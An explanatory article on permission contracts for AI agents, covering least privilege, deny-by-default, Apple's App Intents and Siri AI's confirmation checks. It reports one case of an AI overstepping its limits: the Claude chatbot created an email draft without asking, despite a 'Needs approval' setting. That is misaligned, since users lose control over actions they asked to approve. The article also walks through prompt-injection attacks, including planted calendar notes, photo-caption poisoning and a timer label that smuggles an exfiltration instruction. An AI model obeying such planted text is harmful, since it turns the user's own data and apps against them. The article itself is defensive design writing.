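# Permission contracts for AI agents: declaring allowed actions in advance

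## What it means to declare an agent's actions in advance

A permission contract for an AI agent is a machine-readable statement, made before the agent starts work, of which actions it may take and under what conditions. An agent here is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. An action is one operation with its parameters, such as "delete photo" or "send message". "Permission contract" is an umbrella term, and most existing systems supply only some parts of such a contract. For example, Apple's App Intents, the framework apps use to describe actions that Siri can call, mainly supplies the descriptions.

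### One request, handled two ways

Suppose someone asks an agent to move their nine o'clock meeting to ten. An agent that works through the screen begins with a screenshot. The model finds the calendar icon and outputs a click at its coordinates. Software performs the click and takes a new screenshot, in which the model finds the nine o'clock block. The process repeats for the start-time field and the "Save" button. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, built an agent of this kind on Google's Gemini Flash models and let it send up to 16 mouse or keyboard inputs between screenshots.

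The other agent can use a declared action, "move event", which the calendar's developer described in machine-readable form before the agent ran. Once the agent knows which meeting the user means, it makes a single call to `move_event` with the meeting's identifier and new start time.

An agent that clicks on the screen and one that sends a typed call may both set a meeting for ten, but other software can learn more from the typed call before anything changes. A click at a given point on the screen might save the meeting, delete it, or dismiss a notification that popped up a moment earlier. Zhu and Cai (2026) point out in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that window layout, timing and state hidden inside the application all affect what a click means. A typed call names the operation and its arguments, so the service can authenticate the caller, check the values and record the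 request. Clicking works with more software, including old and proprietary programs whose makers never built an interface for other programs.

Success rates do not clearly favour either route. Aggarwal and Welleck gave the same model the same operations through a screen and through text calls, and the scores differed by at most four points, with the screen ahead in two of four competitions. Those competitions involved navigating 3D scenes and marking objects in video, which is very different from office work. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI vs. CLI*, come closer to the calendar case with 440 matched desktop tasks in 18 applications. Their best screen agent completed 59.1% of the tasks, against 48.2% for the best agent that used commands and a library of ready-made skills. When they extended the library, guided by automatic checks on task results, the command agent rose to 69.3%.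 Much of its earlier deficit had come from missing skills. The main argument for declaring actions is therefore that a call can be inspected before it runs, but gaps in the list of actions can leave many tasks unfinished.

### The agent loop

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on the company's Claude models, describes the cycle that both kinds of agent share. The developer's program sends the model the user's message and a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a machine-readable specification of its inputs. Anthropic's example tool `get_stock_price` has one required parameter, a string called `ticker`. To call a tool, the model outputs a structured request that contains, according to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, an identifier for the call, the tool's name and the input values. The program runs the operation and sends the result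 back with the conversation so far. The model then proposes another call or finishes with an answer.

A model can affect a calendar or a mailbox only through code that runs the calls it proposes. That code can check each call against a contract and block any that the contract doesn't allow. A place where this check happens is called an enforcement point.

Where a permission check has to run depends on where the tool runs. Anthropic runs web search and a few other tools on its own servers, and the developer's program usually sees those calls only after they have finished, so any check that could stop them has to run on Anthropic's side.

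Screen control goes through the same loop. Anthropic publishes a ready-made `computer` tool for operating a desktop, and the developer's code executes each call to it. An agent that clicks is therefore also calling a declared action, but the declaration covers only the click, so a contract that allows clicking in general lets the agent activate anything under the pointer.

### Declaration, request and grant

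People use the word "permission" for at least three things, and much confusion about agents comes from running them together:

- A **declaration** is an app's description of what it offers. The calendar app declares `move_event`.
- A **request** is a program's statement of the access it wants. The assistant asks for access to the calendar.
- A **grant** is a decision by a user, an administrator or the system that gives the agent authority to act. Dana, whose calendar it is, taps "Allow".

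App Intents is mainly a system of declarations. Declaring an action makes it available to call and describes its inputs, but nobody has asked Dana anything yet, and the declaration alone does not give anyone's consent. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) make the same distinction between the tools an agent can invoke and the operations it has authority to perform. They also distinguish a grant from an approval, which is an explicit confirmation that lets a sensitive operation go ahead or widens an existing grant. Grants do not expand by implication either, so authority to read a document need not include authority to send it to someone.

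A call may need more than one approval. Zhu and Cai distinguish between the model proposing a call, the surrounding software checking it against policy, and the service giving final authorization. In Dana's case, the model proposes moving the meeting and the assistant's code finds that the contract allows it. The calendar server may still reject the move because a colleague organised the meeting and only he can change its time.

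### The parts of a contract

A full contract needs to settle who may call, which actions they may call, what types of value each parameter takes, which of those values are acceptable, whether any further condition applies, and what happens to everything left off the list. For Dana's assistant it could be as short as this:

```
caller:        calendar-assistant, acting for Dana

action:        list_events
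  day:         date; today up to 30 days ahead
  confirm:     never

action:        move_event
  event:       ID of an event on Dana's calendar
  new_start:   date and time; 08:00-18:00, within 14 days
  confirm:     if the event has other guests

anything else: block
```

The agent first calls `list_events` for today, which returns the day's meetings and their identifiers. It then proposes `move_event` with the identifier of the nine o'clock meeting and a start time of 10:00. The enforcement point checks the caller and confirms that the action is on the list, that both values have the right type, and that 10:00 is within the limits. Because the event has two other guests, it shows Dana the proposed change and waits for her answer. If the model had given "later" as the start time, the type check would have stopped the call, and the limit check would have stopped a start time of 21:00. The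 enforcement point would block any call to `delete_event`, because the contract does not list that action.

Even this contract leaves out side effects. Moving a meeting with guests usually sends each guest an email, but neither the action's name nor its parameters show that. Zhou and Zhang propose "effect contracts", which describe the resources an operation may touch, the data it may send and to whom, and the changes it may make elsewhere. Checks based on these descriptions may block legitimate work if the developer lists effects the tool cannot produce, and may miss any effects the developer omits. The descriptions also become outdated, since a tool can begin to forward data to an outside service while its name and parameters stay the same.

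The limits also have to survive translation into whatever the calendar service actually checks. Suppose the assistant's code turns Dana's contract into a credential that means only "may edit this calendar". The service will validate that credential quite correctly and then accept a deletion, or a meeting at 21:00, unless some earlier check stops the call. Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as a condition on sets:

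α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

Here P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the set of credentials and rules that implement it. E(M(P)) is the set of effects those controls let through, α restates these effects in the policy's own terms, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy allows. In words, the contract must permit everything the running system lets through. The system need not let through everything the contract permits, but a stricter implementation prevents some useful work.

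### Least privilege, complete mediation and deny-by-default

The reasoning behind such contracts is much older than language models. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for systems that several people share in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Three of these principles apply directly to agents.

Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the privileges their job requires. This mainly limits the damage from an accident or error. It also makes the cause easier to find, because fewer programs could have misused any given privilege. Dana's assistant cannot delete events, so the model cannot delete them through it by mistake.

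An agent chooses how to do a job, and that choice affects which permissions it needs. One plan for moving the meeting reads a single day's events, while another downloads a year of events and uploads them all to an outside scheduling service. The second plan may need all of its permissions, even though the task doesn't require the extra ones. Zhou and Zhang therefore apply least privilege to the choice of plan as well. They propose that, among the plans that would do the job well enough, the agent should look for a plan π whose required permissions A(π) are within the current grant G, or A(π) ⊆ G. The system should consider a wider grant, a reduced task or a question to the user only if the agent finds no such plan.

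Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object and to be able to identify the source of each request. Designers should be wary of reusing the result of an earlier check, since someone may have withdrawn the authority in the meantime. Complete mediation is harder to achieve when agents can both call actions and operate the screen. If the enforcement point blocks `move_event` but the agent can open the calendar window and drag the meeting, the contract constrains very little. Zhu and Cai recommend that such hybrid agents prefer structured calls and keep the same policy checks on both routes.

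Deny-by-default is the current name for what Saltzer and Schroeder called fail-safe defaults: the system starts from no access and lists the conditions under which it allows some. They argued for this approach by comparing what happens after a mistake. If whoever writes Dana's contract forgets to list `move_event`, the assistant fails the first time it tries to move an event, and Dana complains the same morning. If they list forbidden actions instead and forget `share_calendar`, everything appears to work, and the omission may go unnoticed until somebody takes advantage of it.

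### Two senses of "capability"

In operating-system theory, Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as "an unforgeable ticket". Presenting it proves the right to use the object it names. The idea goes back to mid-1960s designs for computers that ran many people's work at once. Each computation had a list of capabilities, and each entry pointed to one object, such as a segment of memory, and recorded whether the computation could read, write or execute it. Programs referred to entries by number and could change the list only through special instructions that the system controlled, so a program could not invent an entry for itself.

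Software documentation often uses "capabilities" in a weaker sense, to mean a list of what a program is able to do. Such a list grants no authority, so another program gains nothing by copying the line `move_event` from Dana's contract. The contract's `caller` line also depends on a separate mechanism to establish who is calling. A capability in the older sense needs no such lookup because possessing it proves authority, which is also why a leaked one is dangerous.

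### Indirect prompt injection

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker tries to redirect an agent by putting instructions in content it will read, without talking to it directly. For example, he might send Dana an invitation for nine o'clock with instructions in the notes field for any assistant handling the event to also delete the rest of the day's meetings. When the agent calls `list_events`, the result includes those notes and enters the same conversation as Dana's request. Michael and Roesner (2026) observe in *How Agents Ask for Permission* that agents "unavoidably conflate instructions and data", so the model may treat the note as part of its task.

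In Zhou and Zhang's account, such text can provide evidence without granting authority. If Dana asks the agent to send a report to a partner's contact person, the agent may properly use a trusted directory to establish that this person is Alice. But if a retrieved document tells the agent to copy in Bob, that would be a new disclosure, and the document's presence in the conversation doesn't authorize it.

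A language model cannot reliably enforce that boundary by itself, because it would have to judge the action after reading the attacker's text. A check outside the model compares the proposed call with the contract and does not use the wording of the invitation. If the note leads the model to propose `delete_event`, the check still blocks the call, because the note cannot add `delete_event` to the list of allowed actions.

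Some developers use a second model, rather than ordinary code, to check the first model's calls. Michael and Roesner warn that attackers can adapt to such reviewers. Of the 21 research systems they surveyed, twelve leave the decision to fixed rules or to the user. In commercial products, it can be harder to tell what makes the decision. In May and June 2026, they set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval" and saw the chatbot create an email draft without asking. The logged call contained `approvalRequired: false`. When they asked, Claude said it had inferred permission from their prompt. They concluded that a model had reviewed the call in the user's place.

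Fixed rules block only the actions that fall outside them. If the attacker uses the note to request that the meeting move to 17:00, the call will have the right name and types and stay within the limits. Dana's assistant will therefore pass it to the confirmation screen, where she has to notice that she said ten, not 17:00.

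## How an app declares its actions to Siri

Developers of iPhone and Mac apps write their App Intents declarations in Swift, Apple's programming language. The declarations cover an app's content as well as its actions. Apple calls a declared action an "intent", meaning the action itself rather than the user's intention.

### Intents, entities and queries

An intent is a Swift type with typed parameters and a function called `perform()`, which contains the code that does the work. Apple's *Secure your app*, a session from the company's developer conference in June 2026, uses an imaginary social network for tea drinkers called Loose Leaf. The app's intent for deleting photos looks like this, slightly shortened:

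```swift
struct DeletePhotoIntent: DeleteIntent {
    var entities: [LooseLeafPhoto]

    func perform() async throws -> some IntentResult {
        // Implementation
    }
}
```

The only parameter, `entities`, is a list of photos, and the declaration doesn't limit how many one call can delete. Loose Leaf's developers can add a check to `perform()` that refuses a request to delete, for example, 500 photos at once.

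`LooseLeafPhoto` is an entity, a type that represents a piece of the app's content. Apple's main documentation page for the framework, *App Intents*, gives the example of a music app with entities for songs and albums and an intent to play them. For a parameter with only a few fixed values, such as a sort order, the developer declares an enum instead.

An entity has an identifier, a label that people can read, and a query, which is the code that finds particular items. Axiom, an independent reference for App Intents, illustrates the pattern with songs. Adapted to Loose Leaf, it would look roughly like this:

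```swift
struct LooseLeafPhoto: AppEntity {
    var id: String
    var caption: String

    static var typeDisplayRepresentation: TypeDisplayRepresentation = "Photo"
    var displayRepresentation: DisplayRepresentation {
        DisplayRepresentation(title: "\(caption)")
    }
    static var defaultQuery = LooseLeafPhotoQuery()
}

struct LooseLeafPhotoQuery: EntityQuery {
    func entities(for identifiers: [String]) async throws -> [LooseLeafPhoto] {
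        // Fetch photos by ID
    }
    func suggestedEntities() async throws -> [LooseLeafPhoto] {
        // Return photos the user is likely to want
    }
}
```

The app needs a query because the developer can declare a photo type in advance, but not which photos Dana will post next week. When something outside the app refers to a photo by its identifier, `entities(for:)` returns the photo. The app can also add its entities to the index of Spotlight, Apple's system-wide search, where Siri can look for them.

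### What the system can read without launching the app

Apple states in the same documentation that when a developer builds an app, the compiler generates the information Siri and other system features need to discover and use the app's intents, entities and enums. The list of actions therefore exists before anyone opens the app, so the system doesn't have to launch the app to discover its actions.

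The app's own code still has to run to look up content or carry out an action, but the whole app may not need to start. Apple engineers told developers in an online session on 5 November that an action can run through an App Intents extension, a separate component that ships with the app. Gubarenko (2026) wrote up their answers in *Apple Intelligence Group Lab 11/5/26*.

The compiler produces the list, so the developers can add an intent to Loose Leaf only by shipping a new version of the app. The names and types that the compiler records may not reveal side effects inside `perform()`, as with the guest emails in Dana's calendar.

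### Schemas

Developers name their intents in many ways, so software can't depend on a name such as `DeletePhotoIntent` to identify what an intent does. Apple therefore publishes schemas, which are predefined descriptions of common actions and types of content, and groups them into domains such as photos, mail and files. A developer applies a schema to an intent to identify it as the app's version of a common action. In an example from Apple's *App schema domains*, an email app's intent adopts `.mail.createDraft`, and the system can then call that intent to create a draft in the app. Apple's *Files* matches each schema for file managers with phrases a user might say.

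Loose Leaf's developers need to change only the opening lines of their intent:

```swift
@AppIntent(schema: .photos.deleteAssets)
struct DeletePhotoIntent {
    var entities: [LooseLeafPhoto]
    ...
```

With the schema in place, Siri's model can choose the intent as one of its tools. Apple's speakers call this adding the action to the "Siri Toolbox". The schema also provides defaults for when Siri asks the user to confirm an action or unlock the device.

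### One request from start to finish

Suppose Dana says, "Delete the Loose Leaf photo of the broken teapot."

1. Siri's model receives her request together with descriptions of the available tools. It chooses `DeletePhotoIntent`, which the compiler recorded when Loose Leaf's developers built the app.
2. Siri has to work out which photo she means. It can search the Spotlight index if Loose Leaf has added its photos there. If the photo is on screen, the app may have linked the display to the matching entity, an option listed in the App Intents change log that Apple publishes.
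3. The model fills in the parameter. The proposed call amounts to `DeletePhotoIntent` with a list containing one photo, say number 8142.
4. The system evaluates the risk of the action and may ask Dana to confirm. If she declines, the intent never runs.
5. The system runs `perform()`. Loose Leaf's code deletes the photo and returns a result, and Siri can tell Dana that the photo is gone.

Siri relies on a language model to choose both the intent and the photo, and Apple's speakers warn that a prompt injection can exploit either choice. In what they call action poisoning, the attacker influences which action runs, so Siri might delete a photo when Dana asked only for a summary of her feed. In data poisoning, the attacker influences the action's parameters, so Siri might delete the wrong photo when Dana asks it to delete one.

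### From SiriKit to Siri AI

Apple opened Siri to other companies' apps in 2016 with a framework called SiriKit. At first, SiriKit covered only fixed domains, such as calls and messages. App Intents followed with iOS 16 in 2022 and let developers declare their own actions for Spotlight and for Shortcuts, Apple's app for building automations.

The two frameworks then coexisted for several years. In the Apple forum thread *App Intents migration path for SiriKit domain intents (INStartCallIntent, INSendMessageIntent)?*, Apple engineer Ed Ford advised a developer to keep using SiriKit for starting calls and sending messages. He would not discuss whether those functions might move to App Intents later.

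In June 2026, Apple (2026) announced Siri AI, a new version of the assistant that can search a person's messages, emails and photos and take action in apps. In a separate announcement, Apple (2026) presented App Intents as the way for developers to connect their apps to it. Apple also deprecated SiriKit, meaning developers should stop building on it, according to a software agency's summary of Apple's developer conference (Lushbinary, *WWDC 2026*, 2026) and an article on an Italian Apple blog (Melamorsicata, *App Intents*, 2026). Observer reports that Siri AI began reaching users as an English-language beta in September and added five more languages in October.

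At launch, Siri AI could take actions in other companies' apps only through schemas, which left out many apps that already used App Intents. In *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, zulfishah asked what to do with an app whose intents create tags and attach them to contacts, since no schema seemed to match. In another thread, *Adopting AppIntents and AppEntities for Apple Intelligence*, a developer with very similar intents said the intents already worked in Shortcuts and asked whether Siri AI would use them too.

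Another participant in zulfishah's thread pointed to Apple's sample code, a hiking app with a `TrailEntity` that belonged to none of the published domains. Someone using that app could not ask Siri to compare routes, and the developer had no supported way to add this. Later in the thread, a developer said Apple's engineers had repeatedly stressed in a question session that Siri could discover entities without a schema but could act only through intents that adopted one.

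The same developer suggested a way around the restriction. An app could contain its own agent, and Siri could pass requests to it through the schema for sending messages. The developer had not tested this. It would defeat much of the purpose of declaring actions, because the system would register only a call to send a message, while the agent that received it might delete files or place orders.

### The developer preview of 3 November 2026

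Apple lifted the restriction in a developer preview on 3 November, alongside the first betas of iOS 27.3 and the matching iPad, Mac and Vision Pro releases. Tsai (2026) quotes the announcement in *Siri AI Open to “All” Developers*. Any app can now offer Siri AI its own custom actions through App Intents. Apple's examples are checking a delivery, booking a reservation and placing an order. Siri AI can also show any entity in the Spotlight index, whether or not it fits a schema. Morgan (2026), a developer whose own app had not fitted the old system, complained in *Finally, Apple Frees us from Domains* that developers had had to "squeeze our apps into boxes Apple picked".

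A developer must mark a custom intent as a tool before Siri AI can use it, even if Siri could already run it in response to a set phrase. Gubarenko reports the engineers' explanation that choosing a tool from free speech is a different problem from matching a phrase the developer wrote in advance. If Apple had opted in every existing intent, obvious requests might have worked while unusual wordings failed. The separate step encourages developers to test Siri's behavior before release.

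Each app can offer at most 40 tools, and the engineers advised developers to expose only as many as users need for meaningful actions. In *Notes from Apple's Siri AI Labs*, Voorhees (2026) reports that requests using these tools go through Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system for AI. He also reports that Apple still recommends schemas where they fit, because it has already made sure Siri responds to them.

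The model does not always have access to an app's tools. According to the engineers, they become available when, for example, the user names the app, has it on screen or has a Live Activity (a continuously updated status display) from it, or when a search returns one of the app's entities. Infobae retells an example from Apple in which someone orders a ride, follows the car's approach on the lock screen and then asks Siri to change the pickup point without naming the app.

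This selection gives the model fewer irrelevant tools to choose from, but it does not mean Dana has given permission to use the selected tools, since Dana may have opened Loose Leaf only to look at photos.

As of November 2026, only developers can use the preview's new functions. Levytam (2026), in *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers*, reports that developers can test their integrations internally and, from spring, submit them to the App Store. Voorhees expects iOS 27.3 in January, based on previous years, so it will probably arrive before the apps that use custom tools and skills. Siri AI remains unavailable on iPhones, iPads and Apple Watches in the European Union.

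### App skills

The preview introduces app skills for requests that take several steps. A skill is a set of instructions for how Siri should combine actions. The developer supplies it with the app as a Markdown text file with a short structured header. Voorhees reports that Siri can chain up to 32 tool calls when following a skill.

Viticci (2026), in *Siri AI's Evolution Is Both Surprising and Obvious*, examined the beta's code to see how Siri loads these files. Siri begins with only the names and descriptions of the available skills. When one seems relevant, a tool called `view_skill` adds the skill's full instructions to what the model reads for that turn. Apple included three skills of its own in the first beta, including one for selecting and editing text in Notes. Viticci also found that, in its file-management skills, Apple explains App Intents tools by comparing them to Unix shell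 commands.

A skill suggests a sequence of actions but does not enforce it. In the documentation that Viticci quotes, Apple explains that Siri "may need additional guidance on which intent to use for a complex request". A developer can use the skill to assign an intent to each step, give the order of the steps, explain how to tell similar items apart and list things Siri should not do. Apple presents all of this as guidance for the model and, in the quoted passage, mentions no check that would block a call made out of order. Melamorsicata likewise describes skills as guiding Siri without guaranteeing a fixed sequence.

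Suppose Loose Leaf's developers write a skill for clearing out old photos, and the skill tells Siri to make a backup before deleting anything. The model may usually follow that instruction, but it could skip the backup by mistake or because of an injected instruction. If the order matters, the developers have to enforce it in ordinary code, for instance by making `perform()` block the deletion of any photo that has no backup.

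### Who may call a declared action

The photo-deletion intent has no equivalent of the `caller` line in Dana's calendar contract. Apple decides which parts of the system can use intents, and its documentation lists Siri, Spotlight, Shortcuts, widgets, on-screen controls, the iPhone's Action button and the Apple Pencil. People choose in advance which actions a shortcut runs, and in what order, and what the Action button does. With Siri AI, a model selects the action at the time of the request.

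Because of the opt-in, developers can offer a custom intent to Shortcuts and withhold it from Siri AI's model. Anders Borum, one of the developers whose reactions Tsai collected, would also like to offer some intents only to Siri AI, because an action that suits a shortcut is not always the best tool for a model.

An app may also contain its own agent, built with Apple's Foundation Models framework. The app declares that agent's tools in a separate form, which Crosley, a developer who argues for adopting App Intents, calls a parallel contract. In Apple's Loose Leaf example, ordering tea is a tool for the app's own agent, and deleting a photo is an intent available to Siri.

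Access for other companies' agents is much less certain. Melamorsicata describes Siri as the only agent that Apple allows in through App Intents. Before the June conference, MacRumors' *Apple Working on Plan to Allow AI Agent Apps*, citing The Information, reported a plan to let people choose among several chatbots for use with Siri. MacRumors added that it was unclear whether Apple would open more of iOS to them. The existing ChatGPT integration could not read a user's email or other personal information.

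Apple's beta software also reportedly contained text connecting App Intents to the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets agents call tools from different suppliers. *Apple betas lay MCP groundwork for Agentic AI*, an undated press report from iThinkDifferent, attributes the finding to 9to5Mac. If Apple completed such a connection, outside agents might be able to call the same intents as Siri. But the evidence is text in unfinished software, and the report acknowledges that Apple had announced no such feature.

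App skills may be easier to reuse with other agents. Viticci reports that Apple supports the open Agent Skills format, and the developer Steve Troughton-Smith, also quoted by Tsai, said that agents such as Claude and Codex could use the same files. An agent could learn from the file how Loose Leaf's actions work together, but it would still need some way to call them.

### Why developers declare actions, or hold back

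The main reason to declare actions is to keep an app reachable when people ask an assistant instead of opening the app themselves. Crosley argues that an app without App Intents is invisible to Apple Intelligence, Apple's collection of AI features, and that requests may go to a competitor's app. Melamorsicata makes the same case with an example in which the assistant can move a meeting and check a train but cannot locate a parcel, because the courier's app has declared no actions. Observer reports that Siri as a whole handles more than 2.5 billion requests a day, but that figure does not show how many involve Siri AI or other companies' apps.

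Many developers seem willing to integrate their apps with Siri. ETV Bharat's *Apple Expands Siri AI App-Integration To All Developers* (2026) reports that Apple had already allowed thousands of developers of popular apps to build integrations for specific tasks before the November preview. The Apple engineers described opting in an existing intent as a small code change. Testing takes longer because the developer has to check whether Siri picks the right tool across many wordings and may need to revise descriptions and parameters several times.

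Apple's speakers warn that destructive actions, and actions with effects outside the app, are tempting targets for attackers. Loose Leaf's developers have to decide whether the convenience of offering deletion through Siri justifies the security risk, and which checks to build into the action.

Developers with customers in the European Union gain less from declaring actions to Siri because many of those customers cannot use Siri AI on their phones. Rui Carmo, whom Tsai also quotes, said he had no hope of using it on iOS in the EU and found Apple's invitation to "any developer" vaguely insulting.

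MacRumors, again relaying The Information, reported that some developers also hesitated to integrate with Siri because they feared giving Apple new ways to collect commissions. Apple reportedly told some of them that it did not plan to charge during the early stages of the partnership but might later. It also held talks with the Chinese companies Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, which did not want to pay fees.

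The November announcement did not include the full terms and policies for experiences that use Siri AI. Infobae reports that Apple promised to publish further details, so developers who build for the preview are doing so before they know the final conditions.

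## When Siri must ask before running a declared action

After Siri's model has chosen an intent and filled in its parameters, the system may ask the user before running it. Apple's engineers said in their June 2026 security session that this decision depends on both the action and the circumstances, so the same intent might run without asking one day and need the user's approval the next. They did not name any action for which Siri always asks.

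### From planted text to an unwanted action

The session deals with outside attackers who try to turn an app against its user. An attacker may want private data, money, access to the microphone or camera, or control of a physical device. The speakers' test case is a Loose Leaf feature called "Organize a tea party", which finds a free date in the user's calendar, selects friends to invite, chooses teas from their profiles and orders the teas.

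The speakers tell developers to start by listing everything that goes into the model's prompt. For the tea party, these are the developers' instructions, Dana's request, her past orders, her saved recipes, her calendar and her friends' posts. They treat the calendar as untrusted because anyone can send Dana an invitation, and the posts as untrusted because any "friend" can write one. They don't mark the recipes as untrusted, but a saved recipe might also contain someone else's text because Loose Leaf users can message recipes to each other.

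Developers should then list the actions and what could go wrong with each:

| Action | Agent that can call it | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Order tea | Loose Leaf's own agent | Spends the user's money |
| Post to the public feed and fetch new posts | Loose Leaf's own agent | Can publish private information |
| Set a brewing timer | Siri | Its label can store instructions for a later attack |
| Delete a photo | Siri | Loses data, especially if the app has no undo |

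In data poisoning, an injection changes a parameter of an action. In the speakers' example, a user wants to message their mother, and the injected text makes the attacker the recipient. In action poisoning, the injection changes which action the model chooses. In their example, a user asks for a summary of an email, but the model instead opens a web page that the attacker controls, with the email's text added to the page's address. The attacker receives the email as soon as the page loads.

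A list of allowed actions often can't stop data poisoning, as with the injected request to move Dana's meeting to 17:00, because the user did ask for that kind of action.

Apple's speakers also use the "lethal trifecta", a rule of thumb from the software developer Simon Willison. He considers an agent most dangerous when it can access private data, read untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. The speakers broaden the last condition to any action with a side effect. Siri AI meets all three because it can search messages and emails, many of which other people wrote, and act in apps.

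Researchers have not solved indirect prompt injection, so the speakers tell developers to try to reduce the risk. They recommend deterministic checks, which follow fixed rules, as a baseline because their guarantees are easier to audit and reason about. Developers can then add measures that work only some of the time.

### The check between choosing and running

For an intent that Siri's model has chosen, the check runs in this order:

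1. The model proposes the intent and its parameters.
2. The system passes the intent's risk metadata, Apple's internal record of its side effects, to a component called Risk Evaluation. This metadata is static, so it doesn't change from one request to the next.
3. Risk Evaluation also receives the current state of the system and combines the two into an overall level of risk.
4. If the risk is high, the system asks the user to confirm. Otherwise the intent runs.
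5. If the user confirms, the system runs `perform()`. If the user declines, it never invokes the intent.

The speakers give deleting something from the device, sending data out, and changing content that other people share as examples of risky side effects. Apple, rather than the developer, attaches the metadata to each schema, and an intent receives it by adopting the schema.

Because Apple classifies the side effects, Loose Leaf's developers can't forget to declare deletion destructive, and they can't describe it as harmless to avoid a prompt. But a schema describes a common action, not the code a particular app runs. Suppose Loose Leaf's `perform()` deletes a photo and also notifies everyone who commented on it. Nothing in the session suggests that the photo schema's metadata would cover the notifications.

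In the developer forum thread *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents*, an Apple engineer explains that the system uses "dynamic risk evaluation" to trigger confirmations and requests to unlock the device, and that developers can also configure these checks for certain situations. In another thread, *Structuring Multi-Step Confirmations and Disambiguation in Siri Voice UX*, an Apple engineer writes that Siri "may automatically confirm" schema-based intents with side effects, such as deletions. This is consistent with the session, in which a destructive side effect makes Siri more likely to ask but does not guarantee that it will.

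### Deleting a photo

Loose Leaf's `DeletePhotoIntent` adopts the `deleteAssets` schema, which Apple classes as destructive. Siri is therefore more likely to ask Dana for confirmation when she tells it to delete the photo of the broken teapot. If she declines, Siri doesn't delete the photo.

Suppose Dana asks only for a summary of her feed, and a post in the feed contains an instruction to delete her photos. If the model tries to follow it, Siri asks her about deleting photos when she expected a summary, so she has a good chance of noticing that something is wrong.

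An attack that changes the parameter is harder to notice. Dana asks Siri to delete the teapot photo, but text planted in a caption leads the model to select photo 2210, a picture from her sister's wedding. Siri asks her to confirm the deletion, which she expects because she requested one. She can catch the mistake only if the confirmation shows which photo Siri is about to delete and she looks closely enough. The speakers don't describe what the confirmation displays.

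### Setting a timer

Loose Leaf's brewing timer adopts the `createTimer` schema, which has an optional text field for a label. The model decides what to write in that field, so the timer may not be as harmless as it looks. However, asking for approval every time someone makes tea would be tiresome.

An attacker could use the label like this:

1. Someone publishes a post with a hidden instruction to set a timer. The instruction also dictates the label, which tells any assistant reading it to send Dana's latest message to a certain address.
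2. Dana asks Siri to summarise her feed. The model reads the post and proposes a timer with that label.
3. The system treats timers as safe and creates it without asking.
4. The next day, Dana asks how long her timers have left. Siri fetches the list, and the attacker's label enters a new conversation.
5. The model may now follow the instruction, although Dana has not opened her feed that day.

The speakers therefore consider it unsafe never to ask for confirmation before running `createTimer`, so Risk Evaluation also uses the state of the system. For example, it could let Dana set a timer without confirmation from an empty conversation, but ask her first if the model has just read strangers' posts. The speakers say that the system detects such in-between cases, but they don't specify which facts it uses.

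The next day's request may be harder to judge. Timers are normally the user's own data, so the system would have to record that this label came from an untrusted post, or treat every label as untrusted. The session doesn't cover how Siri handles such stored text. If the model proposes sending a message after reading the label, that action goes through its own risk check, which gives the system another chance to stop the attack.

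### Unlocking the device

People can talk to Siri without unlocking their phone, which is useful when they are cooking or carrying something. But someone who picks up Dana's locked phone can also ask Siri to delete her photos, with no prompt injection needed. The main protection is requiring the device to be unlocked before a risky action runs.

For a custom intent, the developer sets this requirement in one line:

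```swift
static var authenticationPolicy: IntentAuthenticationPolicy = .requiresAuthentication
```

An intent that adopts a schema gets that schema's default policy, which Apple sets according to how sensitive the action and its data are. The developer can replace the default only with a stricter policy. In the session's example, the speaker assumes that `deleteAssets` requires authentication by default. If Loose Leaf's developers try to let deletion run on a locked phone, the app doesn't compile, and the error message includes the minimum policy Apple allows.

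This is the firmest guarantee in Apple's design because the compiler enforces it before the app is installed. Like Zhou and Zhang's condition on implementations, it lets the app allow less than the schema does, but not more.

But unlocking the phone doesn't show that Dana wants a particular action. If she unlocks it and asks for a summary of a poisoned feed, a deletion the attacker wants will satisfy the authentication policy, so she needs a confirmation to be able to refuse it. On a locked phone, a confirmation alone would offer little protection, since whoever is holding the phone could approve the deletion.

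Custom intents have no schema default that limits the developer's choice, so Loose Leaf's developers have to remember to set a suitable policy on each one. The speakers urge developers to review how all their intents behave on the lock screen.

### When the app runs its own agent

If an app contains its own agent, built with the Foundation Models framework, its developers write the policy for asking the user themselves.

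Developers can put the confirmation request in `.onToolCall`, code that the framework runs after the model proposes a tool call and before the tool runs. Apple's presenter uses it to ask the user before the agent orders tea.

The speaker's code checks the name of the proposed tool. If it isn't `orderTeaTool`, the code returns and the tool runs. If it is, the app asks Dana. If she refuses, the code throws an error, and the framework skips the tool and returns to the agent loop. Apple provides the point where this code runs, but developers have to write the function that asks for confirmation.

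This rule is easy to read, unlike Siri's risk check. Dana must approve every tea order, whatever its size and whatever the model has read.

The speaker points out that a single callback runs before all the agent's tool calls, but this version asks for approval for only one tool and lets the others through. If Loose Leaf's developers later add a tool called `orderTeapotTool` and forget to update the callback, the agent can buy teapots without asking. A safer version would follow the deny-by-default principle by listing the tools that may run without approval and asking about all others.

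The framework also lets developers change what the model reads. With `.historyTransform`, Loose Leaf can wrap posts from the public feed in tags that mark them as untrusted, a technique called spotlighting. An attacker may be able to write a post that overcomes the tags, so the speakers treat spotlighting as working only some of the time. The same code can replace personal information, such as a phone number, with a placeholder, so the model never receives it and can't leak it. These changes last only one call to the model, so the app must apply them again on the next pass through the loop.

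### Custom intents without a schema

The session does not explain how Siri's risk check handles custom intents. The speaker says that all intents have risk metadata, but then adds that the metadata technically belongs to the schemas, and a custom intent has no schema to get it from.

Apple's session and forum answers do not establish what risk metadata an intent outside the schemas receives. This hardly mattered while Siri AI could act only through schemas, but the preview of 3 November ended that restriction.

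Apple could handle the risk of custom intents in at least three ways. It might give every custom intent a cautious default, so Siri could ask for approval even to check a delivery. It might assume a low risk, which would let some harmful actions run without approval. Or the system might infer the side effects from another part of the declaration. The session's version of `DeletePhotoIntent` without a schema is written as a `DeleteIntent`, a general type for deletions, and the system could infer from this that the action is destructive. The speakers don't say whether it does.

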